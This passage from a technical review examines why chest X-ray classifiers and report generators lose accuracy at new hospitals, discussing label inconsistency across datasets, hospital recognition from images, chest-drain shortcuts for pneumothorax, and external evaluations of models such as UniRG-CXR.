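Cohen and colleagues argue that labels are the main problem. They trained classifiers on several datasets, including MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, using one frontal image per patient. They adjusted each classifier's scores on its test data to rule out badly placed thresholds as an explanation.

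Cardiomegaly, edema and effusion carried over best. "Infiltration", a vague term for a light patch in the lung, carried over worst. Classifiers trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on PadChest, or the reverse, tended to rank images without that label above images with it. More than half of the conditions carried over well while the rest gave variable results, which the researchers take as evidence that the images are not the problem. They also found pairs of classifiers that agreed with each other but both predicted a dataset's labels poorly.

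In another experiment, they trained one network with a separate output for every combination of dataset and condition, and pushed the outputs for the same condition to become alike. The outputs for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still differed between datasets, which suggests that no single definition of a nodule, for example, worked for every hospital.

This is good evidence that the labels differ, but weaker evidence that the images don't matter. A change of equipment can also affect the detection of some conditions more than others, since detecting a small nodule depends on fine detail and detecting an enlarged heart does not. The results of Pooch and colleagues fit both explanations. Models trained on MIMIC-CXR perform better on CheXpert, and vice versa, than models trained on ChestX-ray14 or PadChest perform on either. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert share a labeller,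 but their images also have similar distributions of brightness.

Radiologists at each hospital have their own habits about what to call an opacity and when to mention it. For a report generator, these habits are the equivalent of a labelling rule, and a better labeller can't change them.

### Recognising the hospital from the image

Rafferty and Rajan also trained a classifier to identify which of four datasets an image came from, a task where random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Its F1 was 0.993 overall, ranging from 0.921 on CheXpert to 1.000 on MIMIC-CXR and PadChest.

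Letters and markers in the corners of the images would make this easy, but they don't fully explain it. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 frontal images from each of the same four datasets, gave them the same size and file compression, and removed more and more of each image.

| What remained | F1 of the best classifier |
|---|---|
| Area around the lungs, with the top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
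| Lungs and heart only | 99.0% |
| Outlines of the organs only | 88.6% |
| Filled-in shapes of the organs only | 86.6% |

Even bare outlines are usually enough to identify the hospital. Differences in patients and in the mix of views may partly explain this, since the sample included both AP and PA images. The almost perfect scores on lung tissue probably also depend on how each hospital's equipment and software process an image.

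A disease classifier that can recognise hospitals may come to rely on that ability when developers pool images from hospitals with different rates of disease. A classifier trained only in Boston gains nothing from learning what a Boston image looks like, because all its training images look that way. In Rafferty and Rajan's sample, 9.0% of the MIMIC-CXR images have a pneumonia label, compared with 1.9% of those from ChestX-ray14. If a classifier called every MIMIC-CXR image positive and every ChestX-ray14 image negative, it would have a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 49% on the combined images. Without detecting any signs of pneumonia, it would have an AUROC of 0.67 on the combined images, but only 0.5 within either hospital.

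A report generator trained on several datasets could use the same information to choose a writing style, producing terse findings for one hospital's images and a numbered impression for another's. That would raise its score on every training hospital's test set but wouldn't help it at a new hospital.

### Chest drains

Within a single hospital, a classifier can use signs of treatment as a shortcut. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so a classifier can score well by detecting the tube. But the patients who most need the classifier are those whose pneumothorax hasn't been discovered, and they don't have a drain yet.

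*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* reports a test of six image-text models, including CheXzero and MedCLIP, on pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14. The score was an adjusted version of AUPRC, the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity:

adjusted AUPRC = 1 − log(AUPRC) ÷ log(share of images with pneumothorax)

A random classifier gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the patients with pneumothorax had drains than when they didn't. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which was close to guessing on most conditions anyway. (The abstract says that all six did worse without drains, but the detailed results do not.)

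The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP's image network. Its AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the 0.940 and 0.770 of an earlier classifier they cite.

The way Pedersen and colleagues formed their groups may explain part of the difference. They seem to have divided the images without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain, as well as those with it. If every image in a group shows a drain, the drain can't help a classifier detect pneumothorax within that group, so even a classifier that relied heavily on drains might show only a small gap. A program labeled the drains in the images without pneumothorax. It marked 10,494 of 22,931 as having one, which seems implausibly many. It also missed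 drains in three of the five "no drain" images they inspected.

Another possible explanation for the gaps is that a pneumothorax large enough to need a drain is easier to detect. But the shortcut is plausible enough that a good score on inpatients, many of whom are already being treated, is weak evidence that a model will find an untreated pneumothorax in an emergency department.

All of these models were classifiers. A generator trained on reports could learn the same association. It could also learn the opposite one, because radiologists often write that a chest tube is in place and the pneumothorax has gone. The UniRG-CXR report that wrongly ended with "No pneumothorax" began by describing a chest tube.

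### UniRG-CXR on data from other sources

Liu and colleagues took the version of UniRG-CXR trained without IU X-ray and tested it on IU X-ray and on their private collection. The private studies come from inpatient and outpatient facilities across the United States and include no earlier scans. The table gives SembScore, which compares labels, out of 100.

| Test | UniRG-CXR | MedGemma | MedVersa | GPT-5 |
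|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU X-ray, 1/RadCliQ | 2.01 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.12 |
| Private US set, 1/RadCliQ | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| IU X-ray, SembScore | 66.0 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 54.1 |
| Private US set, SembScore | 52.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 37.5 |

UniRG-CXR leads on every score the paper reports for both datasets, including word overlap. This is evidence that its advantage extends beyond the hospitals that supplied its training reports.

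The lead in RadCliQ is similar on the two datasets, about 0.18 on IU X-ray and 0.19 on the private set. With the reciprocal of RadCliQ, the lead is 0.53 on IU X-ray and 0.19 on the private set, mostly because taking the reciprocal stretches differences between good scores. On SembScore, the lead is larger on the private set.

Raw scores from different hospitals are even harder to compare. UniRG-CXR scores 2.01 on IU X-ray, where it had no training data, and 1.23 on first examinations in MIMIC-CXR, where it had plenty. It scores higher on IU X-ray because the Indiana reports are easier to match, not because it reads those X-rays better. GPT-5 also scores higher on the Indiana reports (1.12 compared with 0.79).

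Liu and colleagues compared UniRG-CXR with other outside models, but not with a model trained at the hospital where they were tested. The results therefore show which outside model does best at a new hospital, but not how much worse any of them does than a model trained there.

*AR-RRG* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. Its generator trained only on MIMIC-CXR but beat most of its competitors on some word-overlap scores on IU X-ray, even though nearly all of those competitors had trained on Indiana reports. One of them, R2Gen, had a BLEU-4 of 0.165 after local training. But the models differ in design as well as training data, and the local ones had only a few thousand reports to learn from. The result suggests that a large outside dataset can make up for a small local one, but it doesn't show that a model can move between hospitals without losing performance.

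In a more controlled test, *CliQ-RRG* trained the same generator on either MIMIC-CXR or IU X-ray and then had it write reports for ReXGradient. Label F1 was 0.581 after training on MIMIC-CXR and 0.502 after training on IU X-ray. The paper attributes the difference to MIMIC-CXR being larger and more diverse. Size is probably the better explanation, since MIMIC-CXR comes from one hospital and IU X-ray from a network of them.

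### Tests outside the United States

Most of these tests still use American datasets. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) trains a report generator on MIMIC-CXR and tests it externally on CheXpert Plus, ReXGradient and IU X-ray. These three datasets cover many hospitals, but all are in the United States, and all the reference reports are in English.

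The Seoul study is better evidence about other countries because it used radiologists' ratings, which a foreign writing style affects less directly than it affects word overlap. MedGemma's reports did almost as well in that study as the radiologists' own, but MAIRA-2's and MedVersa's did clearly worse.

Other tests are small or indirect. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) includes 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China, which its developers consider too few to show that one model is better than another. When they gave their generator the diagnoses from the reference reports, its label F1 rose to 0.46. They conclude that much of the loss under changed conditions comes from wrong diagnoses. But 0.46 is low for a model given those diagnoses, so errors in writing the reports or labelling the generated text must also matter.

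*CURE* (2026) uses the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR, which has 3,000 test images with findings agreed on by three radiologists. The collection has no reports, so *CURE* turns the findings into short artificial reports and uses those as references. This avoids translation and differences in local reporting style, and it tests whether the generator names the right findings, though not whether a Vietnamese doctor would find the report useful.

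Reports in other languages are also harder to score. If a generator writes in English and the reference is in Spanish, someone has to translate one of them before scoring, and translation errors then count against the generator. A label score also needs a labeller that works in both languages or works well on translated text.

Liu and colleagues' private set includes outpatients, but they report one score for inpatients and outpatients together. Outpatients' X-rays are more often normal and show fewer tubes, so a model could do well on the combined set while missing the occasional early tumour in an outpatient with a cough. Tests on adults also can't replace tests on children.

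### What do more hospitals add?

Training on data from many hospitals should help a model work at other hospitals, because it learns from a wider range of patients and machines and no single hospital's phrasing dominates. ReXGradient includes data from 79 sites, far more than MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus combined.

The benefit of training on several datasets is easy to overestimate. Cohen and colleagues found that a classifier trained on all of their datasets beat almost all of those trained on one. When they left the test dataset out of training, they found that the improvement had come from training on the same source as the test, not from handling new sources better. The UniRG-CXR results can't be used to tell whether report generators are different, because UniRG-CXR differs from its competitors in training method as well as data. A direct test would be to train the same model with and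 without ReXGradient, then test both versions at a hospital that supplied no training data.

A test on a held-out part of the training source is not an external test. Splitting by patient ensures that nobody appears in both parts, but both still have the same machines, radiologists, report templates and labelling errors, and learning any of these can raise a model's score. This applies to ReXGradient too, because many of the sites in its private test set probably also supplied the public data. Keeping every study from some hospitals out of training would make the test much more convincing. Even then, those hospitals might share software or reporting habits with the training hospitals if they belong to the same health system.

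A classifier can also improve on other hospitals' X-rays without training on them. The classifier that scored 0.700 on CheXpert did better when it was trained first on artificial X-rays, generated by a model that had learned only from MIMIC-CXR, and then on real MIMIC-CXR images. Its reported AUROC rose from 0.772 to 0.798 on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.700 to 0.732 on CheXpert and from 0.661 to 0.726 on ChestX-ray14. So part of the original drop in performance at other hospitals came from how the classifier was trained, not from a lack of their data.

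Researchers disagree about whether a hospital should train an outside model on local data before using it. Pooch and colleagues recommend testing the model on local images and suggest training it further on a small local dataset. Cohen and colleagues oppose local training because the model may only be adapting to local biases in the labels. Both arguments have merit for report generators. If a hospital wants reports in its own style, local training is a good way to get them. But the same training would raise word overlap even if the model missed as many fractures as before, so the hospital would need radiologists to check the model's reports against the images before and after training.
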